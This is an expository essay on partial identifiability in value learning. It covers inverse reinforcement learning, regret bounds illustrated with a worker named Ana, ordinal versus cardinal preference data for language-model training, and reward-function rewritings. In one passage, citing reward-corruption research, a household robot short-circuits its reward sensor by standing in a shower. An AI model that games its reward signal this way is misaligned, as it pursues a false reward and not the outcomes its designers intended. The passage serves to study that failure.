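# Deciding which possible human values an assistant should be allowed to misidentify

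## What behaviour can reveal about a person's values

In value learning, a machine tries to infer what a person wants from evidence about that person, usually their choices, and then acts on the result. The machine might be a navigation app, a household robot or a software assistant with access to someone's calendar. Designers use value learning because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form a machine can use. But different wants can lead to the same choices, and a machine that observes only the choices cannot determine which wants produced them, yet must still act.

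Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each action the program might take in each situation, with higher numbers for better results. A policy gives the action to take in each situation, or a probability for each possible action. Chess has an obvious reward function, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. With those rewards, a program can play against itself until it beats the best humans, but nobody has a similar formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

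Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and infers the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function it could pursue by itself. A reward function still ranks the options in a situation a person never faced, where a copy of that person's policy is little help.

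The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) notes that economists use the same idea to infer what workers value from the job offers they accept, and how doctors weigh risk against benefit from the treatments they choose.

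Each candidate account of what a person wants, usually in the form of a reward function, is a value hypothesis. A value hypothesis predicts nothing until someone adds a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The simplest behavioural model has the person always take the best available action. A more forgiving one, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, include among the standard cases, is Boltzmann rationality. Here the person takes action $a$ with probability

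$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is how good the action is in the long run by the person's own lights and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks well. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. With $\beta = 1$ and two options, one of them better by 1, the person takes the better option about 73% of the time. As $\beta$ grows the mistakes disappear.

Demonstrations are not the only kind of behaviour a machine can learn from. Paul Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program at work. The viewer marked one clip as better, or the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare (in which case the researchers left it out). They then fitted a reward function so that the difference in reward between two clips predicted which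 one the viewer would pick, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same formula as the canonical one for training language models on people's preferences between two answers:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to two options with $\beta = 1$, so preference comparisons need a behavioural model just as demonstrations do. They also give information only about the difference $r_i - r_j$, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same.

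### Hypotheses that fit equally well

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same behaviour. Kang proves that this can be true of two different kinds of people. The first always takes the best option, but her tastes shift slightly from moment to moment in ways nobody else can see. The second has steady tastes but places some value on varying what she does. Economists usually assume people are like the first, while machine-learning researchers usually assume they are like the second. Under certain assumptions about the size and shape of the shifts, both people choose with identical probabilities, so an observer can't tell which of them made a given series of choices, however long it is.

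The feasible set contains every value hypothesis consistent with the data and the assumptions. Ng and Russell worked out exactly what it looks like for a person who always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: a reward function $R$ belongs to the feasible set if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

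In the formula, $R$ lists the reward for arriving in each state of the world. $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from state to state if the person acts as observed, and $P_a$ holds the same probabilities if the person takes action $a$ instead. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards, and the inequality requires that the observed action lead to a future at least as good as the alternative would. Each such inequality rules out some reward functions, and those that satisfy all of them are feasible.

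Many reward functions are consistent with a person's observed behaviour. The one that assigns zero to everything always is, since a person who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used a rule of thumb to choose the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Later researchers proposed other rules. Rawat and Rust describe the field's algorithms as different principles for picking one reward function from a set that all fit. This description is fair, but slightly alarming, because the person's behaviour doesn't support any one of them over another.

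The surplus arises even if the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action, because there are more unknown rewards than independent frequencies. In a situation with three possible actions, the observer must find three rewards from only two independent frequencies, since the third follows from the other two. This leaves one unknown per situation. Economists often remove it by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation in advance. Rawat and Rust rightly call this "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for changed circumstances may be wrong too.

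### Points and sets

Econometricians have worried about this problem for longer than computer scientists have. They call it the identification problem, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the defining challenge of their work with observational data. An answer is point identified if unlimited data would narrow it to a single value, and partially identified if unlimited data would narrow it only to a set of values.

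The economist Charles Manski gives a simple example about people who do not answer surveys. Suppose a town wants to know how many residents favour a new road. Of those it asks, 80% reply, and 60% of the replies are in favour, so at least 48% of the town is in favour. The 20% who did not reply might all be against the road or all for it, so the true figure lies between 48% and 68%. The width of this interval equals the share of people who did not reply. If a fifth of residents never reply, surveying ten times as many people does not narrow the interval.

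In symbols, with $y = 1$ for a resident in favour and $z = 1$ for a resident who replies,

$$P(y{=}1) = P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1) + P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}0)\,P(z{=}0).$$

The survey gives every term on the right except $P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}0)$, which describes the views of people who did not respond and can be anything from 0 to 1.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 percentage points. With that response rate, the formula shows that the poll by itself allows any true figure from about 0.7% to 99.4%. Almost everyone believes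 that the voters who did not respond were divided, so the extremes of that range are not serious forecasts. But that belief comes from outside the poll, and so does the belief that these voters resembled the respondents, which reduces the range to a single number.

Weaker assumptions can also be useful. If the town has good reason to think that between 30% and 70% of its silent residents favour the road, the interval shrinks from 48–68% to 54–62%. Manski recommends first finding out what can be concluded from the data alone, then seeing how much each further assumption narrows the range of possible answers. Skalse and colleagues apply the same approach to reward learning, with the feasible set in place of the interval. Other researchers had mostly added assumptions until a single reward function remained.

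### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the ambiguity in inferring values from behaviour is only a matter of representation. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same person as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in different units. Adding a constant to the rewards or changing their scale makes no difference to what that person will do, and neither do some other rewritings.

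A second kind of ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few situations. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. The agent may care only about $x$, or it may also like another square, $y$, a little and prefer routes to $x$ that pass through $y$. Both accounts fit its behaviour in that maze, but moving the walls distinguishes them. In one rearranged maze, the agent settles for $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11, which shows that it values $y$ and gives some idea of how much.

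An experimenter who could freely redesign the agent's surroundings would need few such tests, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Without new surroundings, the agent's values are hard to infer accurately. In Amin and Singh's simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the best square was worth 10, the best method they found that used a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for several types of feedback. Some layouts left only a narrow range of possible reward functions and others left a wide one, and this difference came from the layout rather than the amount of feedback.

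Ambiguity about a person's values is hardest to resolve when we don't know how irrational the person is. Amin and Singh could resolve the ambiguity they studied because they assumed an agent that never errs. Stuart Armstrong argues in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible circumstance could not infer the person's values without assuming something about how rational the person is. The same action can be explained as pursuing a want under one behavioural model and as a mistake under another.

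These problems differ from random error, which averages out. A viewer who clicks on the wrong clip adds random error, as does a person who picks the worse route one morning because she is tired. Dominitz and Manski's formulas make the contrast exact for polls. The part of the error due to sampling variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of respondents $N$ grows, while the worst-case error due to non-response does not depend on $N$. Similarly, an assistant that has watched a user for five years may have removed nearly all the random error and be no closer to knowing what the user wants.

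### Ana's late evenings

Ana works late every evening. One value hypothesis is that she likes the work, paired with a behavioural model in which she does what she likes. The other is that she would prefer free evenings but stays at her desk from habit. Both predict that she will work late tonight, as they did for every evening so far. They are therefore observationally equivalent on everything her software assistant has seen, and another year of late evenings would not favour either.

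Seeing Ana in a different situation might help. If her office closed for a month, the assistant could watch what she did with the time. But a strong enough habit would have her open her laptop at home, and an assistant that allows for habits that strong still couldn't tell whether she wanted to work. Ana's case is ambiguous partly because the assistant has seen her in too few situations, but seeing more might not resolve it, because the assistant also doesn't know how far her actions serve her wants.

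The assistant can make one of three arrangements for her. How good each one would be for Ana depends on which hypothesis is true:

| Arrangement | Ana likes the work | Ana works from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 10 | 0 |
| Free evenings | 0 | 4 |
| Shorter hours | 3 | 3 |

An action's regret under a given value hypothesis is how much worse it is than the best available action. If Ana likes the work, the assistant's best action scores 10, so free evenings have a regret of 10 − 0 = 10 and shorter hours a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. If she works from habit, the best action scores 4, so extra work has a regret of 4 and shorter hours a regret of 1.

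| Arrangement | Regret if Ana likes the work | Regret if Ana works from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 0 | 4 |
| Free evenings | 10 | 0 |
| Shorter hours | 7 | 1 |

No row has a zero in both columns. Arranging extra work serves Ana if she likes her job but fails her if she is stuck in a habit, and arranging free evenings does the reverse. Either way, the assistant risks misidentification, which means acting on a value hypothesis other than the true one. Shorter hours cause some loss in both cases, though the losses are far from equal, and are not the best arrangement in either case.

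Choosing to guard against a loss of 10 rather than a loss of 4 because 10 is larger assumes that a unit is worth the same in both columns. The example stipulates this, but Ana's behaviour could not have established it, for the same reason that it cannot show whether her rewards come in dollars or cents.

Whoever designs the assistant must therefore decide which of the two possible Anas it may get wrong, and on what grounds. More observation of the same kind will not settle this.

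## Why every learner must fail under some value hypotheses

Suppose Ana's assistant has a year of her evenings on record and must now choose one of the three arrangements. The record is the same whether she likes the work or works from habit, so the assistant will respond in the same way to either Ana. Adding up the two regrets for each arrangement shows what that costs:

| Arrangement | Regret if Ana likes the work | Regret if Ana works from habit | Sum |
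|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Free evenings | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shorter hours | 7 | 1 | 8 |

In every arrangement, the two losses add up to at least 4, so they cannot both be below 2. Whatever the assistant does, Ana loses at least 2 under one of the hypotheses.

The argument works for any two observationally equivalent hypotheses. Let $r_1(a)$ and $r_2(a)$ be the regrets of action $a$ under each of them, and let $p(a)$ be the probability that the learner takes action $a$, which allows for learners that choose partly at random. The data have the same distribution under both hypotheses, so $p(a)$ is also the same under both. The learner's expected regrets are $\bar r_1 = \sum_a p(a)\,r_1(a)$ and $\bar r_2 = \sum_a p(a)\,r_2(a)$, and

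$$\max(\bar r_1, \bar r_2) \;\ge\; \tfrac12(\bar r_1 + \bar r_2) \;=\; \tfrac12 \sum_a p(a)\,[r_1(a) + r_2(a)] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \min_a\,[r_1(a) + r_2(a)].$$

The first step holds because the larger of two numbers is at least their average. The last step holds because an average of several sums cannot be lower than the lowest of them. For Ana, the bound is a little loose because the lowest worst-case loss an assistant can achieve is 2.8. The methods for finding that value come later, in the discussion of worst-case protection.

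The assistant may still happen to choose the arrangement that suits the real Ana, but it could not know from the record that it had done so.

### More data, better learners and coin tosses

Watching Ana for another year would not help her assistant. It faces what *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls an identification problem, which persists however large the sample grows.

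A different kind of data can solve such a problem, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows. The paper studies how a "student" model should weight the error-prone labels it learns from, which come from several weaker models, its supervisors. It constructs two worlds in which the unlabelled data and the supervisors' answers are identical, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Any procedure for choosing the weights has an expected regret of at least 1/4 (in squared error) in one of the worlds, however much unlabelled data it gets and however many trial students it trains. Equal weights give a regret of exactly 1/4 in both, so here the halving argument gives the true minimum for worst-case regret. Examples with correct labels would distinguish the two worlds.

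The argument about Ana applies to more capable learners too, because it assumes only that the learner's choice depends on the data. A more capable program would find patterns that a simpler one misses, but no pattern in Ana's evenings is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Some other impossibility results apply only to certain types of learner. For example, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that one class of imitation-learning algorithms cannot guarantee an error below 1/4, even with infinite demonstrations.

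A capable program may also have read thousands of accounts of overwork and concluded that people in Ana's profession usually stay late from habit. This helps, but it relies on extra evidence and on the assumption that Ana resembles those people. If the program acts on that assumption and Ana is an exception, she bears the regret.

Randomising helps somewhat. If the assistant always makes the same arrangement, its best choice is extra work, with a worst-case regret of 4. If it instead arranges extra work with probability 3/4 and free evenings with probability 1/4, the expected regret is 2.5 for an Ana who likes the work and 3 for an Ana who works from habit, so the worst-case expected regret is 3. A fair coin would be a poor choice, with expected regrets of 5 and 2. No choice of probabilities brings both expected regrets below 2. These are averages over many draws, but the actual Ana gets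 one arrangement and its full regret.

When the hypotheses agree about what to do, the argument doesn't show that the assistant must fail under one of them. Suppose the assistant only has to decide whether to back up Ana's files. She wants the backup whether she loves her job or resents it, so backing up the files has a regret of 0 under both hypotheses. The smallest sum is then 0, and so is the bound. The assistant can make this decision correctly without knowing what Ana wants from her evenings.

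### When every hypothesis remains possible

Ana's assistant considers only two hypotheses. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked how well a learner can do when it has ruled out almost no hypotheses. The learner receives a reward signal that may be false. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

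If the true reward function could be any function with values between 0 and 1, and the signal could distort it in any way, then every policy provably has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. However the robot behaves, some reward function consistent with the signal it observes gives it at least half the maximal regret.

The proof pairs each reward function $R$ with its mirror image, $1 - R$, which is high wherever $R$ is low. Since any distortion is possible, some distortion of the mirror image produces the same readings the robot gets under $R$, so the robot acts the same way in both cases. Suppose it acts for 10 steps, and under $R$ the best policy would collect a total of 9 and the worst a total of 1. A policy that collects $x$ under $R$ collects $10 - x$ under the mirror image, so the best possible total there is also 9. The robot's regret is therefore $9 - x$ under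 $R$ and $x - 1$ under the mirror image. The two regrets add up to 8 for every $x$, so at least one of them is 4 or more, which is half of the largest regret possible.

The robot therefore has no safe choice, because the reward it pursues may be false whether it stays in the shower or leaves to bake cakes.

In Ana's case, half the maximal regret would be 5, yet her regret from extra work is never more than 4. The general bound doesn't apply to her because her two hypotheses aren't mirror images of each other. The mirror image of an Ana who scores the three arrangements 10, 0 and 3 would score them 0, 10 and 7. If the assistant had to consider her too, the regrets under those two hypotheses would add up to 10 for every arrangement, so whichever one it chose, the regret would be at least 5 under one of them. This third Ana wants free evenings as much as the first wants to work, but she works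 late anyway, so her behaviour doesn't rule her out. Only an assumption about how far people act against their own wishes could do that.

Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", since a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection to the truth. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the signal and the true reward are related. Even that may not be enough, because in a second result they limit how many situations can have false rewards and make high true rewards plentiful, yet programs that use probabilities to reason about the possible corruption can still suffer nearly maximal regret. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the half-maximal bound to a person whose degree of rationality is unknown.

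### Knowing which answer is better, but not by how much

Training language models on comparisons between answers runs into the same difficulty. These comparisons are ordinal, meaning that they record which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Cardinal feedback records both. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred of the available language models.

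The proof needs two prompts and two models. The first model gives the better answer to the first prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the second. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. They would supply identical comparisons, no matter how many were collected, so any method would give them both the same model, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

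Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100. Model B gives slightly better answers to the other two, each worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but choosing it would lose 99.6. If model A had instead corrected a misplaced comma, an improvement worth 0.1, model B would have been the right choice, and the comparisons would have looked the same.

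The problem arises because no single model is best on every prompt. Training often improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with, and nothing in the training indicated which of these trade-offs people would accept.

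Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose one answer over another is an unreliable measure of how strongly they prefer it. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for comparisons, converts choice frequencies into differences in reward. But nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as about equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which gives no frequency.

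Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate how much a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They treat a language model as having $m$ ways of producing an answer, and further training as learning which one to use for each query. When queries greatly outnumber these ways of answering, for every method that learns from comparisons there is some utility function under which the best attainable model is better by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and free of error. Choice frequencies don't reliably solve the problem, because under one version of the Bradley–Terry model the factor can grow in proportion to $m$. However, a number of cardinal answers proportional to $\log^2 m$ is enough to keep the factor below a constant.

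To collect such answers, Whitfill and Slocum asked people what they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. Five labellers provided more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements, which took about 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. Many of the judgements look sensible. One labeller gave a value of 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message, "#NAME?", with a full answer about data structures. Replacing one adequate definition of "nuclear family" with a better one was valued at 0.13.

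In the first experiment, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum then checked whether each training method favoured the same one. In another experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the willingness-to-pay data and compared it with one trained by ordinary DPO.

| Measure | Comparisons only | Willingness to pay |
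|---|---|---|
| Favoured the preferred model (401 cases) | 83.29% | 90.27% |
| The same, where the methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.33% | 91.67% |
| Matched the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the theorem's practical importance, because in those rows the labellers judged whole models directly. The full training run gave smaller gains, and both trained models lost nearly all their contests with GPT-4. The method also got worse at matching preferences about style, as one would expect if it improves accuracy where people say they care most without improving it overall.

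Cardinal answers also need assumptions, however. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, their method always finds the most preferred model, but the proof assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller. Their labellers stated amounts without paying them. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier experiments in which stated and paid amounts did not differ much, but those experiments did not involve chatbot answers. To put all labellers on one scale, they also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which removes any real difference in how much labellers care about good answers. On a separate set of examples, labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

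None of these assumptions is absurd, and treating a fatal error like a typo is surely worse. But a high offer may come from someone who cares a great deal or from someone who has plenty of money, and we can't tell which from the offer alone. Zhao and colleagues similarly caution that cardinal data help only if they are a good proxy for what people value.

### People who are still learning what they like

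Most work on inferring values assumes that the person already knows what to do. People often don't, and their early experiments might contain information that their settled routines lack. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person from her actions when only she can see how rewarding they were.

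They first assume that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, falls towards zero over time. An observer can then learn what she likes best simply by guessing, in each round, that her previous action is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than she does, so the observer's average loss also falls towards zero.

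A no-regret learner's actions may not reveal how much she likes the alternatives. Suppose she has two options and takes the first in every round. She might value the first at 1 and the second at 0, or she might value both at 1/2. She is a no-regret learner in either case, and her actions are the same. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them, however many rounds she plays. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that in general a no-regret learner reveals only her preferred action in each situation.

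If the assistant assumed that Ana was a no-regret learner, it could dismiss the habit hypothesis, because someone who prefers free evenings but never takes them keeps accumulating regret. The record of her evenings alone would not justify dismissing it. Even with the assumption, the assistant would not know whether a free evening would leave Ana worse off by 10 or by 0.1, which it would need to know if her family wanted her home on Fridays.

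An observer can infer more under stronger assumptions about how people learn. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule, she takes worse options less often the worse she believes them to be, so how often she chooses each option indicates how much better or worse she thinks it is than the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the rule's parameter $\beta$ can then recover her rewards, up to a shared constant, with an average error that shrinks over time, provided her own estimates improve fast enough and she keeps trying every option.

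*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar result for an observer who knows the person's learning rule. Under a suitable rule, an option that she abandons after three tries probably looked much worse to her than one she abandons after three hundred. The observer's error cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the expected number of times she tries the option. Some rules reveal nothing about the gaps, even to an observer who knows the rule. For example, a person might pick restaurants at random for a month and then always eat at her favourite. She can be a no-regret learner if the trial period is the right length, but her random choices reveal nothing about her preferences, and her later choices show only which restaurant she liked best during the trial.

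Even an informative learner reveals only what she believes, which may be wrong. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives the example of watching a friend play slot machines. If a good machine pays out badly at first, the friend may think it is a poor one and play accordingly. Under assumptions about how she chooses, the observer can recover how much better she thinks one machine is than another, but not how much better it really is. Even this works only while she is still exploring. Once she plays a single machine nearly all the time, many different estimates of the others would produce the same behaviour. Ana has worked late every evening since the assistant was installed, so if she ever experimented with her evenings, she did so before the assistant could observe her.

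## When a misidentified value does no harm

An assistant can be wrong about what a person wants and still do everything right. Suppose Ana works late because she wants the overtime pay, and not from habit or because she likes the work. This gives a third value hypothesis:

| Arrangement | Ana likes the work | Ana wants the money | Ana works from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 10 | 8 | 0 |
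| Free evenings | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shorter hours | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the assistant thinks Ana wants money when she really likes the work, it arranges extra work, which is also the best arrangement for her. Her regret is 0, as it is for the opposite mistake. She might mind being taken for someone who works only for the pay, but her evenings would go just as well. Confusing either motive with habit does harm her. For example, if she wants money and the assistant leaves her evenings free because it thinks she works out of habit, her regret is 8.

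The least contested criterion is to accept errors that don't change any decision the assistant will make. These errors cause no loss, so there is no need to estimate how likely a loss is or decide whose loss matters more. However, it is hard to determine which errors meet this criterion.

### Two ways to sort the hypotheses

Skalse and colleagues devised a general test for this, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) developed it further. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data a person with those rewards would produce under unlimited observation. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two reward functions are observationally equivalent, so $f$ sorts all reward functions into classes whose members the data cannot distinguish.

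They treat a use of the learned rewards as another function, $g$, which returns whatever the designer wants to compute, such as the best arrangement for tonight. If $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$, it doesn't matter which of the two the assistant believes. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use when, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Skalse and colleagues say that a use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if the use never requires separating values that the data cannot separate.

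Suppose Ana always takes the best of the three arrangements. Liking the work and wanting the money then produce the same data and have the same best arrangement, so an assistant that only plans her evenings can tolerate the ambiguity. But if Ana asks the assistant to draft a job application explaining what draws her to her field, $g$ has to return her motive, and the ambiguity is no longer harmless even though the data are the same.

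Further processing of the data cannot remove an ambiguity, but a second source of data can help if each source distinguishes some pair of hypotheses that the other does not. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities if the environment stays the same.

The behavioural model is part of $f$, so the designer has to choose it before applying the test. The habit hypothesis involves a different behavioural model, and the test as stated doesn't compare it with the other two. Skalse and Abate analyse wrong behavioural models separately.

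### Rewriting a reward function without changing the choices

To apply the test, a designer needs to know which reward functions fall into the same class. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. Three ways of rewriting $R$ account for most cases in which two reward functions share a class.

Positive scaling changes the unit:

$$R_2 = c\,R_1, \qquad c > 0.$$

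Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds the discounted change in that number to every reward:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, let $\Phi$ be 5 at Ana's office and 0 at her home, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to the reward for travelling to the office and 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 to the reward for going home. With the new rewards, Ana seems to enjoy arriving at work and to hate leaving. But if she leaves one step after arriving, the −5 is discounted to 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, which cancels the 4.5 added for arriving. Staying longer gains her nothing either, because shaping also subtracts 0.5 for each further step at the office.

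Redistribution over successor states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_1(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s')].$$

Suppose Ana can pitch to a client who says yes half the time. She might value a yes at 6 and a no at 0, or the reverse. Either way, a pitch is worth 3 to her on average, so she is equally willing to make one. Redistribution also allows any reward for an outcome that never happens.

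Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three rewritings turns one into the other. Liking and money fail this stricter test. Multiplying Ana's scores for liking by 0.8 turns the 10 into 8, but the 3 into 2.4, not 2.

The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the assistant could bid for a project that gives Ana extra work with probability 28% and otherwise leaves her with free evenings. If she likes the work, the bid is worth 2.8, less than the 3 she would get from shorter hours. If she wants money, the bid is worth 2.24, more than the 2 she would get from shorter hours. The same arrangement is best under both hypotheses, but if she can't be sure of getting it, whether the assistant should bid depends on which hypothesis is true. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving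 the whole ranking for a related reason: learning programs often fail to find the best policy and end up with another.

Keeping only the best policy the same allows much more rewriting. One can give every state $s$ any new long-run value $\psi(s)$ and then choose any rewards that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were best under $R_1$. How much of this freedom remains depends on the behavioural model and the type of data:

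| Unlimited data of this type | What remains ambiguous | Settles the best policy? | Settles the whole ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the best actions of a person who never errs | Every rewriting that keeps the same actions best | Yes | Rarely |
| Choices under the Boltzmann rule | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Choices of a person who values variety | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
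| Comparisons of short sequences of events, with Boltzmann errors | Rewards for impossible events | Yes | Yes |
| The same comparisons without errors | At least scaling and rewards for impossible events | Not in general | Not in general |

The answers in the last two columns hold only in the environment that produced the data. For rewards that don't depend on the outcome, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for people who value variety to much more general sets of states and actions. Again, only potential shaping and the rewards for events of probability zero remain ambiguous.

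A person who makes mistakes reveals more about her motives than one who doesn't. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, Ana would choose shorter hours on about one evening in 1,100 if she likes the work and one in 400 if she wants money. If she never erred, she would choose extra work every time under both hypotheses. But Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes, and also on unlimited data. A real Ana might skip late work because she has a cold, whatever her motives for working.

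The first row of the table also depends on the generous assumption that the person takes every action tied for best. Someone who always orders tea may be indifferent between tea and coffee. If the observer allows for such unseen ties, the reward function that assigns zero to everything fits the data again, and the data no longer determine even which policies are best.

### A dull, well-paid job

Now suppose a recruiter offers Ana a dull job with a high salary.

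| Arrangement | Ana likes the work | Ana wants the money |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 10 | 8 |
| Free evenings | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter hours | 3 | 2 |
| Dull, well-paid job | 2 | 12 |

If Ana cares about liking her work but the assistant thinks she cares about money, it now accepts the new job on her behalf. The new job is worth 2 to her and her old one was worth 10, so the mistake leaves her 8 worse off. The opposite mistake leaves her 4 worse off, because an Ana who wants money keeps a job worth 8 when she could have had one worth 12. Neither mistake did any harm the day before, when the new job had probability zero. For the same reason, nothing Ana did by then could have shown what the new job was worth to her.

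Skalse and Abate define a distance between reward functions that can measure this change. It is 0 when two functions rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that worst-case regret, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is small if and only if the distance is small. For a single repeated choice like Ana's, one subtracts each hypothesis's average score from its scores, rescales the results to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them. With the three original arrangements, liking and money are 0.03 apart. Adding the dull job raises the distance to 0.56.

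Even a change much smaller than a new job can make a misidentified value harmful. Suppose the client who used to accept half of Ana's pitches now accepts 51%. If she values a yes at 6 and a no at 0, the average value of a pitch rises only from 3 to 3.06. But her past behaviour is also consistent with values of 1,003 for a yes and −997 for a no, which averaged 3 before the change and now average 23. If she instead values a yes at −997 and a no at 1,003, the average falls to −17, and she should stop pitching.

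Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If a behavioural model leaves redistribution ambiguous, as all the standard ones do, then observationally equivalent reward functions can be as far apart as the scale permits whenever there is any difference in how actions lead to outcomes. The same is true of potential shaping when the discount factor changes, as long as actions affect what happens next. In the commuting example, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the later −5 count as only −2.5, so the rewards on a round trip to the office, which used to cancel, now add up to 2.

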